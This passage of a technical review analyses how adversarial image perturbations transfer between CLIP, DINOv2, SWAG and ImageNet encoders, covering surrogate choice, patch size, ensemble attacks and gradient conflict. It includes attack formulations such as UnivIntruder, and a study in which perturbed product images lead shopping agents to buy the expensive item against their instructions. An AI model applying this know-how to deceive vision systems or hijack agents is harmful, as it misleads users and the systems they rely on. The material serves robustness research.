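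The linear theory doesn't predict this asymmetry. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer should be too. Something about the attack's path on OpenAI's L/14 must make the resulting perturbations less general. The attack was also less complete on that model, which kept more accuracy than any other surrogate on adversarial images made with it (3.3% on ImageNet-100 and 8.2% on ImageNet-20). Twenty attack steps may be too few for this model, but nobody has tested this.

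The ConvNeXt-XXL kept more accuracy than any other target against all six surrogates. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to its different architecture, but its size may matter as much. Images made on LAION's L/14 and H/14 left the smaller ConvNeXt-L with 36% and 31% accuracy, no more than they left the two ViT-B/32 models, which started from a lower clean accuracy. For these two surrogates, moving from a ViT to a convolutional network reduced transfer no more than moving from 14-pixel to 32-pixel patches.

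### Similarity scores from a targeted attack

Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000 images to make each resemble a chosen target picture, and scored every pair of models in a pool that included six CLIP ViTs. Their standard settings are a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. For this comparison, they left out two of their improvements to the attack so that the scores would reflect the surrogates.

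| Surrogate | OpenAI B/32 | LAION B/32 | OpenAI B/16 | LAION B/16 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION "L/14" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/32 | – | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.58 | – | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI B/16 | 0.37 | 0.27 | – | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | – | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
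| LAION "L/14" | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.44 | – |

The table's row for a LAION "L/14" probably belongs to a model that Zhao and colleagues elsewhere call "G/14". Their list of checkpoints contains no LAION L/14, and its only LAION models with 14-pixel patches are an H/14 and the larger bigG/14. The four surrogates they selected with the help of this table include a LAION "G/14", which has no row under that name. The safest reading of the "L/14" row is a large LAION ViT with 14-pixel patches, so the table's two "L/14" models should not count as a pair with the same architecture.

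The score is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues don't define it, but it is almost certainly the target model's cosine similarity between the altered image and the target picture, since their attack maximizes the same quantity on the surrogate. A perfect attack would then score 1, but an attack with no effect would usually score above 0, because CLIP's image embeddings occupy a narrow part of the space and even unrelated photographs usually have a positive similarity. This baseline varies between checkpoints, and Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

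Between the two B/32 models, the transfer score is 0.58 from LAION's to OpenAI's and 0.49 the other way. As a target, LAION's B/32 also gives lower scores than OpenAI's for all eight other surrogates in the full table, by 0.04 to 0.10, so the gap of 0.09 is about what the change of target would produce on its own.

The accuracy figures support the asymmetry somewhat better. On ImageNet-100, adversarial images made with LAION's B/32 reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's B/32 by 91% in relative terms, while images made with OpenAI's model reduced the accuracy of LAION's by 79%. Images made with the larger LAION surrogates reduced the accuracy of both B/32 models by 58% to 59%.

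Low scores are just as hard to interpret. With OpenAI's L/14 as the surrogate and LAION's B/32 as the target, the score is 0.24. That may be close to no transfer, since the weakest surrogate for that target in the full table, a model trained without any text, scores 0.21.

Comparisons within a column avoid the problem, because the target and its scale stay the same. They also allow a check of one study against the other. The studies share four checkpoints (OpenAI's B/32, B/16 and L/14, and LAION's B/32), which form twelve ordered pairs. Ranking the pairs by Zhao and colleagues' score and by relative loss of accuracy on ImageNet-100 gives a rank correlation of 0.87. Both rankings put LAION's B/32 attacking OpenAI's B/32 at the top and OpenAI's L/14 attacking LAION's B/32 at the bottom. The pairs are not independent observations, because they share models. Still, one attack was targeted and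 ran for 300 steps while the other was untargeted and ran for 20, so the agreement suggests that the differences between pairs are largely due to the models.

### Patch size

The clearest pattern in both tables is that the two B/32 models are each other's strongest surrogates. Against OpenAI's B/32, LAION's B/32 scores 0.58 and the four surrogates with smaller patches score between 0.34 and 0.39. Against LAION's B/32, OpenAI's B/32 scores 0.49 and the others score between 0.24 and 0.34. Accuracy shows the same pattern. OpenAI's B/32 kept 7% accuracy on images from LAION's B/32 and at least 34% on images from any other surrogate, even the much larger H/14.

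The H/14 is the best single surrogate on average, but an attacker targeting a B/32 would do better with another small, old B/32 than with the strongest model in the pool.

The penalty for mismatched patches mostly runs in one direction. On the two B/16 targets, the B/32 surrogates do about as well as the other B/16 does:

| Target | From the other B/16 | From the two B/32 models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16 | 0.57 | 0.55 and 0.53 |
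| LAION B/16 | 0.53 | 0.53 and 0.61 |

| Target | From the other B/32 | From the two B/16 models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.58 | 0.37 and 0.39 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.49 | 0.27 and 0.34 |

Accuracy in these pairs also falls more when images transfer from the B/32 to the B/16 than in the other direction. On ImageNet-100, OpenAI's B/16 loses 62% of its accuracy on images from OpenAI's B/32, and the B/32 loses 52% on images from the B/16. The difference is larger between OpenAI's B/16 and LAION's B/32, where the B/16 loses 72% and the B/32 loses 44%.

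Matching the surrogate's patch size to the target's doesn't seem to help at 14 pixels. Adversarial images made on the large LAION model, which has 14-pixel patches, score 0.43 or 0.44 against OpenAI's L/14, as do images made on either B/16 model. When the large LAION model is the target, OpenAI's L/14 is the worst of the five surrogates.

Zhao and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A ViT divides the image along a fixed grid, so the gradient with respect to the pixels has a pattern tied to that grid, and shifting the image by a few pixels can change the pattern completely. A perturbation fitted to one grid may therefore have little effect on a model that uses another. On a 224-pixel image, a grid of 14-pixel squares shares no interior line with a grid of 32-pixel squares, which is consistent with the poor transfer from L/14 and H/14 to B/32.

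Misaligned grids can't explain why B/16 surrogates do badly against B/32 targets, or why transfer in the opposite direction works so well, because every line of the 32-pixel grid is also a line of the 16-pixel grid. Perhaps a coarse pattern fitted to a 32-pixel square still works when a B/16 splits the square into four, while patterns fitted separately to four 16-pixel squares partly cancel when a B/32 combines them. Neither study tests this guess.

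### ResNets and ViTs

All of these surrogates were ViTs. Huang and colleagues also tested convolutional surrogates and found that ResNets transferred poorly to ViT targets, while ViTs did transfer to ResNets. They compared four kinds of CLIP encoder (ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT-B and ViT-L), using universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255. The ViT-B surrogates transferred relatively well, but no single encoder transferred well to every target.

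All four ResNets in the basic pool from which Huang and colleagues drew surrogates were trained on YFCC15M or CC12M, which contain roughly 15 million and 12 million image-text pairs. Most of the ViTs were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pairs. Training on so little data may make the ResNets poor surrogates regardless of their architecture.

The older methods that Huang and colleagues used as baselines provide a better comparison. Their developers had made universal perturbations on OpenAI's ResNets and ViT-B/16, which were trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. Huang and colleagues tested these perturbations on nine CLIP encoders. The table gives the relative loss of performance, in per cent, for zero-shot classification (averaged over eight datasets) and for finding the right caption for an image in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The names in parentheses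 identify the images used to make each perturbation.

| Method | Classification, ResNet surrogate | Classification, ViT-B/16 surrogate | Retrieval, ResNet surrogate | Retrieval, ViT-B/16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC (Flickr) | 24.3 | 51.6 | 21.3 | 43.8 |
| C-PGC (MSCOCO) | 24.2 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 39.0 |
| ETU (Flickr) | 25.2 | 49.8 | 17.2 | 40.2 |
| AdvCLIP (NUS-WIDE) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

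With C-PGC and ETU, the ViT surrogate did about twice as much damage to classification as the ResNet surrogate, and between 1.6 and 2.3 times as much to retrieval. The nine targets include the surrogates, so the averages may include a little white-box success, but this can't account for the gap. Even if the C-PGC perturbation made with the ViT surrogate had destroyed all of ViT-B/16's accuracy, the average loss on the other eight encoders would still be about 46%. Excluding the ResNet surrogate from its own average could raise that loss to at most 27%.

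Seven of the nine targets are ViTs, however, so these averages mostly show that adversarial images made on ResNet surrogates transfer badly to ViTs. They provide little evidence about transfer between ResNets. The evidence on transfer from ViTs to ResNets comes from Huang and colleagues' comparison by architecture, in which the ResNets were less well trained.

Measured transfer depends heavily on the attack method. AdvCLIP used the same ViT-B/16 as the other two methods, but the nine encoders lost only 3% of their accuracy to its perturbation, instead of 50%. AdvCLIP was designed for an attacker who has the encoder from which the victim built their system, so its poor transfer to unrelated encoders is unsurprising. Someone who tested only AdvCLIP would wrongly conclude that adversarial images hardly transfer between CLIP models.

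### Separating the causes

Checkpoints differ in several ways at once, and these studies separate some of the differences better than others.

Patch size is the factor these comparisons isolate best. LAION's B/16 and B/32 are in the same size class and were trained on the same dataset, and their checkpoint names list the same number of training examples (34 billion) and similar batch sizes. Against OpenAI's B/32, LAION's B/16 scores 0.39 and its B/32 scores 0.58. OpenAI's B/16 and B/32 differ in the same way, and score 0.27 and 0.49 against LAION's B/32. Smaller patches also make the sequence longer, with 196 patches instead of 49 for a 224-pixel image, so the effect could come from sequence length rather than the patch grid.

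The influence of model size is much less clear. LAION's L/14 and H/14 share a patch size and a dataset, and the larger H/14 was the better surrogate on all four of Inkawhich and colleagues' tasks, but the gain was small. On the six ImageNet-100 targets that both attacked, average accuracy fell to 29% with the H/14 and 32% with the L/14. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that size may explain the H/14's success. OpenAI's models show the opposite trend. The L/14 is the largest of the three and the worst surrogate on average in all four tasks, and it has the lowest score in every column of Zhao and colleagues' CLIP table. It was also the most popular zero-shot checkpoint on Hugging Face in June 2023, so an attacker who chose the most popular model would have had a weak surrogate for every target except that model itself.

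Pairs with the same architecture, such as the two B/32 models, show how much transfer remains when the weights change. They can't show why some is lost, because the two training runs differ in starting weights, data and details of the recipe. Separating out the effect of training data requires a paired comparison across several architectures. Isolating the effect of the starting weights would require two models trained on the same data with the same recipe from different random seeds, and neither pool contains such a pair.

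The effect of architecture type is the hardest to isolate. OpenAI's ResNets and ViT-B/16 were trained on the same data, but their results are available only as averages over mostly ViT targets. The ConvNeXts can be compared with LAION's ViTs trained on the same data, but only as targets, and the smaller ConvNeXt was about as easy to fool as a ViT whose patch size differed from the surrogate's. The evidence supports the claim that CLIP ResNets are weak surrogates for ViTs, but not that there is a general barrier to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

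## Transfer between CLIP and encoders trained in other ways

Adversarial images often transfer in both directions between CLIP and encoders trained without captions. These include ImageNet classifiers, which learn from class labels, and Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The transfer rate depends heavily on the attack and on the architecture of the two networks. When images made to fool CLIP also fool these encoders, it suggests that the attack doesn't rely on something peculiar to CLIP's training.

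### From ImageNet classifiers to CLIP

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested six of OpenAI's CLIP encoders (four ResNets and two ViTs). Their only surrogate for the transferred attacks was a ResNet-152, a conventional convolutional classifier. They used one single-step attack and three iterative ones, all untargeted, with a budget of 8/255.

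On CIFAR-10, the CLIP models kept between 60% and 88% accuracy under these transferred attacks. The two ViTs kept at least 84%, and the ResNets mostly 60% to 70%. Fort's CLIP model classified 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the attacks probably reduced the ViTs' accuracy very little. White-box attacks at the same budget were far stronger. Iterative attacks left almost no accuracy, although a single gradient step left between 27% and 63%.

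The ImageNet results are easier to interpret because the benchmark also gives clean accuracy and includes ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same architectures. The next table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the most damaging of the four transferred attacks.

| Target | Training | Clean | Attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 47.9 | 37% |
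| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9 | 51.8 | 13% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 44.5 | 42% |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.3 | 54.5 | 13% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 78.7 | 76.3 | 3% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4 | 61.0 | 4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.2 | 78.9 | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9 | 62.6 | 6% |

The figures measured under attack come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so their margin of error is about three percentage points. The losses of the two B/32 models could therefore be due to chance.

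CLIP training cut the relative loss to about a third for a ResNet target but made no visible difference for a ViT, since the ViTs trained on ImageNet lost just as little. The mismatch between a convolutional surrogate and a transformer probably protected CLIP's ViTs here, as it would any ViT.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is less robust than standard ImageNet models. They compare the accuracy that remains after attack, averaged over many kinds of attack, so their conclusion partly reflects CLIP's lower starting accuracy. The transferred attacks don't support it when the drop in accuracy is measured relative to clean accuracy. These attacks are also a weak test of ImageNet surrogates, because they use a single ResNet and half the budget of most CLIP-to-CLIP experiments.

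### A slightly robust surrogate

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran a stronger test of ImageNet surrogates in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet images a random target class, ran a targeted attack on a ResNet-50 for 300 steps at 16/255, and counted how often other networks classified the images as their target classes. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 classified only four images in a thousand as the target class.

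They then replaced the surrogate with one that had undergone adversarial training. In this procedure, each training step first perturbs the images to raise the network's loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

minimise over weights w: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L( w, x + δ, y ) ]

The radius r limits the length of the training perturbation and so determines how robust the network becomes. A radius of 1 is small enough that, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it would change each colour value by less than one level out of 255. The table gives the targeted success rate, in per cent, for three of the targets.

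| ResNet-50 surrogate | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet ViT | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 3.9 | 77.9 |
| Adversarially trained, r = 0.1 | 11.2 | 33.4 | 84.0 |
| Adversarially trained, r = 1 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 67.0 |

DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and images made with the standard ResNet-50 already fooled it most of the time. The robust surrogates raised success most on the transformers, with the largest relative gain on CLIP. The attacks behind these figures used a loss that directly raises the target class's score. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the robust surrogates still raised success on CLIP from 0.1% to 19.9%.

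Springer and colleagues explain the pattern by the features that networks use. An ordinary ResNet-50 has many fragile features that few other networks share, and an attack changes whichever are easiest to change. A little adversarial training removes the most fragile ones, so the attack must change features that other networks also use. Too much training removes features that the targets still depend on, and transfer falls again.

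This targeted result is better evidence of shared features than untargeted success would be, because a perturbation that merely disrupted CLIP's encoder would rarely produce one chosen class out of a thousand. The ImageNet classifier and CLIP must therefore respond in partly the same way to some small pixel patterns, despite their different training. CLIP was still the hardest of the ten targets to attack for every surrogate and loss, so its training may matter more in targeted attacks than in the untargeted benchmark.

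### ImageNet models as guides for a query-based attack

Even a surrogate that transfers poorly can be useful if the attacker may also query the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* looks for the direction, starting from the clean image, in which the predicted label changes soonest. Each surrogate suggests how to adjust the current direction, and queries to the target show whether the suggestion works. The estimated gradient is

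v = Σᵢ cᵢ pᵢ + c₀ u, where cᵢ = ( g(θ + σpᵢ) − g(θ) ) / σ

Here g(θ) is the distance to the target's decision boundary in direction θ, pᵢ is the direction from surrogate i, u combines many random directions, and σ is a small step. The coefficient c₀ is calculated like the others, with u in place of pᵢ. A useless direction hardly changes the distance, so its coefficient is close to zero and it does little harm.

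The suggestion doesn't have to be very good. According to the paper's analysis, one surrogate improves the estimate once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds roughly √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of colour values. For a 224-pixel image this is 0.002. With that cosine, a pure transfer attack would keep only 0.2% of the white-box effect in the linear approximation.

The table gives the share of images in the CLIP ViT-L/14 experiment for which the attack found a perturbation shorter than the limit of about 12.3.

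| Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 31.3% | 73.4% |
| Five models | 39.2% | 89.8% |

ConViT, a transformer with some properties of a convolutional network, did better than the ResNet-50 as a single surrogate, reaching 58.9% after 10,000 queries. The attack kept adjusting to the target's responses, so these figures are not transfer rates, but they show that the gradients of ImageNet models contain usable information about CLIP's decision boundaries.

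### From CLIP to DINOv2 and SWAG

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the opposite direction on two encoders that can't classify images by comparing them with text. DINOv2 learns to produce similar outputs for different views of the same image, while SWAG learns from noisy labels such as hashtags. To classify OxfordPets images, the researchers froze each encoder and added either a linear classifier or a nearest-neighbour rule, which labels an image according to the most similar training images.

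The same attack, again at 16/255, pushed each embedding away from its starting point. The main surrogates were LAION's ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32, attacked together. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent and includes a smaller DINOv2 model and a smaller SWAG model as surrogates for comparison.

| Surrogate | DINOv2 L/14, linear | DINOv2 L/14, nearest neighbour | SWAG L/16, linear | SWAG L/16, nearest neighbour |
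|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LAION CLIP models | 38.1 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2 B/14 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| SWAG B/16 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 10.6 | 11.1 |

The two CLIP models were almost as effective against SWAG as SWAG's own smaller version. Against DINOv2, they were much less effective than its smaller version but far more effective than SWAG. The comparison slightly favours CLIP because it had two surrogates and the others had one each. Even so, the attack clearly works outside the CLIP family, including on DINOv2, which learned without any text.

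The choice of classifier hardly mattered. The linear and nearest-neighbour versions of each target differed by at most three points, although they use the embedding in different ways. The perturbation must therefore have damaged the embedding itself, so an attacker would not need to know which classifier the target uses.

Transfer between the two non-CLIP families was much stronger in one direction. Images made on DINOv2 reduced SWAG's accuracy to about 15%, while images made on SWAG left DINOv2 with 70%. DINOv2 thus seems to be a good surrogate but a hard target for surrogates from other families. However, Inkawhich and colleagues ran this comparison only on OxfordPets, and their CLIP-to-CLIP results varied widely with the task.

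### Comparing scores in different embedding spaces

Cosine similarity might seem to avoid this dependence on the task. In Zhao and colleagues' scores, for instance, a badly matched CLIP surrogate did hardly better than a surrogate trained without text.

But such scores are comparable only when the same target model measures them. A score measured by CLIP and one measured by DINOv2 can have quite different baselines. Suppose that every unit-length embedding consists of a component shared by all images and a component specific to the image, and that the specific components of unrelated images are at right angles. If b is the usual similarity between unrelated images, then

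score = b + (1 − b)ρ

where ρ is the similarity of the specific components. An attack that raises ρ from 0 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.6 in a space where b is 0.5, but only 0.2 in a space where b is 0. The attack has achieved the same thing in both.

Experiments by Springer and colleagues illustrate the problem. In a second test, they altered images so that the ResNet-50's internal representation resembled that of an unrelated target picture, then measured the similarity in other networks. For the standard surrogate, the average cosine similarity was 0.529 in CLIP and 0.066 in the ImageNet ViT. The similarity was eight times as high in CLIP, even though the attack on class labels with the same surrogate succeeded ten times as often on the ViT as on CLIP.

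Most of CLIP's 0.529 cosine may be its baseline, although Springer and colleagues read CLIP's high cosines as a sign of strong transfer. The change between surrogates is more informative than the raw score, since even a small difference can matter when the baseline is high. With the r = 1 surrogate, CLIP's cosine rose by only 0.084, to 0.613, while success in the attack on class labels rose from 0.4% to 26.7%.

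Measuring the similarity of unaltered image pairs in each space would give the missing b, but even a corrected score would not measure how many labels change.

### From one CLIP model to ImageNet classifiers

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, avoid this difficulty by counting labels. Their attack, UnivIntruder, uses one CLIP model, the LAION-2B ViT-B/32, as a surrogate to make a single perturbation that should cause any image to be classified as a chosen class. The attacker knows the names of the victim's classes but has neither its training images nor a model trained on them.

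UnivIntruder optimises changes in the embedding, not the embedding itself. For an image x with description y, a target class t and the perturbation δ, it computes

image change: D = f( T(x + δ) ) − f(x)

text change: Eₜ = g(t) − g(y)

T is a random combination of small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and flips, and it also blanks out three rectangles. Subtracting the clean embedding removes much of what is peculiar to the attacker's own images, such as a common colour tint. The attack also computes a text change Eₙ for every other class n, and minimises

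L = −log( exp(cos(D, Eₜ)) / [ exp(cos(D, Eₜ)) + Σₙ exp(cos(D, Eₙ)) ] )

This loss moves the image towards the target class more than towards any competitor. Xu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps using images from a larger ImageNet collection, excluding the 1,000 classes in the victims' dataset.

They tested 85 models across four datasets and counted an attack as successful only if the model predicted the target class. The average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with "hen" as the target, it was between 67% and 70%, depending on how they averaged across models. The rate was 85.1% for MobileNets, 63.4% for ViTs and 40.8% for Swin, another kind of transformer. Swin models still ranked "hen" among their top five classes for 99.7% of the images.

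The default budget was 32/255, twice that of most similar attacks. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 96.3% at that budget to 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Ten volunteers in a study could mostly see the perturbation at 32/255 but could still recognise the images. The ImageNet figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a hard-to-see perturbation would work on the same classifiers.

Xu and colleagues also ran three earlier targeted methods with either an ImageNet ResNet-50 or the same CLIP model as the surrogate. Logit Margin and FFT optimise each image separately, while CGNC trains a network to generate the perturbations. The table gives their success rates on ImageNet, in per cent.

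| Method | All targets, ResNet-50 surrogate | All targets, CLIP surrogate | ViT targets, ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT targets, CLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6 | 9.4 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| FFT | 65.3 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 23.6 |
| CGNC | 66.9 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 60.7 |
| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7 | – | 63.4 |

Much of the apparent barrier between CLIP and ImageNet training is again a difference in architecture. CLIP has poor averages as a surrogate unless the attacker uses UnivIntruder, partly because five of the seven groups of targets are convolutional networks, which favours the ResNet-50. On ViTs, CLIP did about as well as the ResNet-50 with two of the older methods, and more than twice as well with CGNC.

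UnivIntruder's advantage on convolutional targets comes mainly from its procedure. Across four architectures on ImageNet, removing the random transformations cut success from 63–85% to 0.4–11.5%. Leaving out the competing classes cut it to 14–25%, and using embeddings themselves instead of changes in them cut it to 45–71%. The attacker need not know the exact class names, since rewording them reduced success by no more than five points.

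Replacing CLIP with SigLIP as the surrogate lowered average success on ImageNet from 69.7% to 51.5%. Success fell against nearly all groups of targets, most of all ViTs (from 63.4% to 14.7%), but rose slightly against Swin, so the average alone doesn't show which models became more or less vulnerable.

### SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and InternViT as targets

Evidence on these newer encoders as targets is thinner. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) studied shopping agents that look at a screenshot and choose between a cheap and an expensive product. Their attack alters the picture of the expensive product by up to 8/255 and succeeds if the agent selects that product despite an instruction to buy the cheaper one. In a probe of different image encoders, they report success rates of 82% for CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT, the encoder of the InternVL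 models.

These figures are indicative at best. Qian and Kang call their success rates descriptive and rounded. Their 82% also matches the white-box result for an agent built on Qwen-VL, so part of the gap may be the usual difference between white-box and transferred attacks. The attack optimises the agent's choice of where to click as well as the image embedding, so a failure is hard to attribute to the encoder. The probe suggests that changing the encoder reduces the danger without removing it, but it can't show which of the three is hardest to fool.

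## Attacking several encoders at once

The best surrogate depends on the target. LAION's ViT-B/32 was the strongest surrogate against OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but one of the weakest against the ConvNeXt-XXL. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the victim runs can avoid choosing a single surrogate by computing one perturbation against several at once. This ensemble attack usually transfers better than an attack on one surrogate, though it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the number of surrogates and how much from their variety.

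### One loss for many encoders

With k surrogates f₁, …, fₖ, the untargeted attack on the image embedding becomes

minimise (1/k) Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) )

A targeted attack maximises the average of cos( fᵢ(x + δ), vᵢ ) over the surrogates, where vᵢ is surrogate i's embedding of the target picture or text. The perturbation δ must stay within the usual budget.

The attacker averages the encoders' losses rather than their embeddings. Huang and colleagues chose this because embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions, as those of OpenAI's B/32 and L/14 do, and such vectors can't be added. Even with equal dimensions, averaging embeddings wouldn't work well, because separately trained encoders use their coordinates differently. A cosine is a single number, so the attacker can average cosines from any mixture of encoders.

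The gradient of an average loss is the average of the surrogates' gradients, so each surrogate's influence on the direction in which a colour value moves is proportional to the size of its gradient there. If three surrogates have gradients of 5, −1 and −2 at one colour value, the average is positive, and the attack moves that value in the direction given by the first surrogate's gradient, even though the other two gradients have the opposite sign.

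### Two CLIP models and DINOv2

Inkawhich and colleagues added surrogates one at a time to their untargeted attack, again at 16/255. They started with LAION's ViT-H/14, their best single surrogate, then added LAION's ViT-B/32 and finally a DINOv2 model. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in per cent, of the CLIP encoders outside the ensemble.

| Surrogates | OxfordPets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
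|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION H/14 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
| LAION H/14 and B/32 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| LAION H/14 and B/32, DINOv2 B/14 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 10.4 |

The first row averages over seven targets and the others over six, because LAION's B/32 moved from the targets to the surrogates. This makes little difference, since on the same six targets the H/14 alone leaves 15.1% on OxfordPets and 25.0% on ImageNet-100.

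Individual targets show where the gain comes from. These are the OxfordPets results for four of the six, rounded to whole percentages:

| Target | B/32 alone | H/14 alone | Both | Both and DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/32 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| LAION L/14 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 45 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 65 | 27 | 20 | 8 |

Against OpenAI's B/32, the ensemble did no better than LAION's B/32 alone, but it gives the attacker nearly the result of the best surrogate without knowing which one that is. Against the two ConvNeXts, whose architecture neither CLIP surrogate shares, attacking both surrogates worked better than attacking either alone. DINOv2 also helped most against these two targets.

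Adding DINOv2 gives the ensemble both a third member and a new kind of training. Inkawhich and colleagues did not try a third CLIP model in its place, which would have helped separate the two effects. They came closer to a controlled comparison in their tests on targets outside the CLIP family, where they varied the third member. The next table shows the accuracy that remained on OxfordPets after the attack, measured with a linear classifier.

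| Surrogates | DINOv2 L/14 | SWAG L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two LAION CLIP models | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| Two LAION CLIP models and DINOv2 B/14 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Two LAION CLIP models and SWAG B/16 | 30.6 | 4.8 |

Attacking three surrogates at once cut the DINOv2 target's accuracy to 2.5% when the third surrogate was a small DINOv2 model, and to 30.6% when it was a smaller version of SWAG. The small DINOv2 model accounts for most of that difference, since it cut accuracy to 3.2% on its own. Against the SWAG target, the two choices worked equally well.

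### When surrogates disagree

A larger ensemble also contains more disagreement between gradients. Liu and colleagues attacked between 1 and 30 ImageNet classifiers together and found that, with a common momentum-based attack, the average gradient after ten steps shrank towards zero as they added models. They call this gradient conflict and suggest that ordinary networks' gradients cancel because they point in largely random directions.

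Some shrinkage is unavoidable. If T gradients have length 1 and every pair has cosine r, their average has length

√( (1 + (T − 1)r) / T )

With an illustrative r of 0.1, that is 0.57 for 4 models and 0.36 for 30, and it never falls below 0.32. The attack also uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a shorter gradient doesn't produce a smaller step. A gradient close to zero could also mean that the attack has finished, because the gradient is zero at any minimum of the average loss inside the budget. The shrinking gradient alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The success rates are stronger evidence. In a comparison with "cat" as the target class, the momentum attack did worse than two methods designed to reduce conflict, although its success also rose with the number of surrogates.

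One of those two is the common-weakness method from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Let z be the altered image, pᵢ the nearest image at which surrogate i's loss has a minimum, and Hᵢ the matrix of second derivatives there, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Then

average loss ≈ (1/T) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (z − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (z − pᵢ) ]

The second term is the extra loss from compromising between the encoders. It is small if the loss is flat around the minima or if the minima lie close together.

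A one-dimensional example shows both effects. Three surrogates have their minima at −1, 0 and 1, all with curvature h. The best compromise is 0, where the average extra loss is h/3. Dividing the curvature by 10 divides this extra loss by 10, while moving the outer minima to −0.1 and 0.1 instead divides it by 100. For an unseen target with its minimum at 0.5, the extra loss at 0 is h/8, which is again small where the loss is flat. The paper's argument for close minima relies on the assumption that the minima follow a normal distribution, so that a small spread among the surrogates suggests a small distance to the minima of other models.

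To bring the minima together, the method visits the surrogates in sequence. It computes the first surrogate's gradient and takes a small step of size β, computes the second surrogate's gradient at the new point, and so on. After the last surrogate, it treats the total movement as the gradient for one ordinary sign step. With two surrogates, the second gradient is approximately g₂ − βH₂g₁, because the image has already moved. Averaged over both possible orders, the sum of the two gradients is

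g₁ + g₂ − (β/2) ∇( g₁ · g₂ )

Moving against this sum lowers both losses and pushes the image towards places where the two gradients agree. The method rescales each gradient to unit length, so it favours gradients with similar directions and not merely a large product. A second component moves the image towards flat regions, where the loss also stays low for nearby images.

Several of the method's inventors also worked on Liu and colleagues' study, so an outside test is useful. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compared ensemble methods using the same four convolutional ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, with ten untargeted steps at 16/255. Their overall averages include the surrogates, so the table gives the average misclassification rate on only the four transformers, which were not surrogates.

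| Method | How it treats the surrogates | Rate on four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Averages them equally | 54.4% |
| Common weakness | Seeks flat, nearby minima | 39.7% |
| SVRE | Reduces the variance between gradients | 54.2% |
| AdaEA | Adjusts each surrogate's weight | 54.1% |
| MBA | Attacks many sampled variants of the weights | 71.0% |

In these figures, only MBA clearly improved on equal averaging, and it works by adding variety to the set of models. The common-weakness method did much worse than equal averaging, and the two other methods that adapt the weights or regularise the gradients did about the same. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such methods outperform equal averaging.

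Both studies may be right. Four surrogates probably conflict much less than 30, and Liu and colleagues ran a targeted attack with 40 steps. For CLIP, Huang and colleagues simply averaged the losses of up to 16 encoders, and their best fixed ensemble used all 16. Nobody has shown that CLIP ensembles of this size need a correction for gradient conflict.

### The logarithmic law

Liu and colleagues then measured how success grows with the number of surrogates. They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, drew random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and attacked 100 images at 8/255 with a version of the common-weakness method. An attack succeeded if a target model gave the chosen class, which was cat, car, ship, deer or bird. For seven target models outside the pool, the results roughly followed

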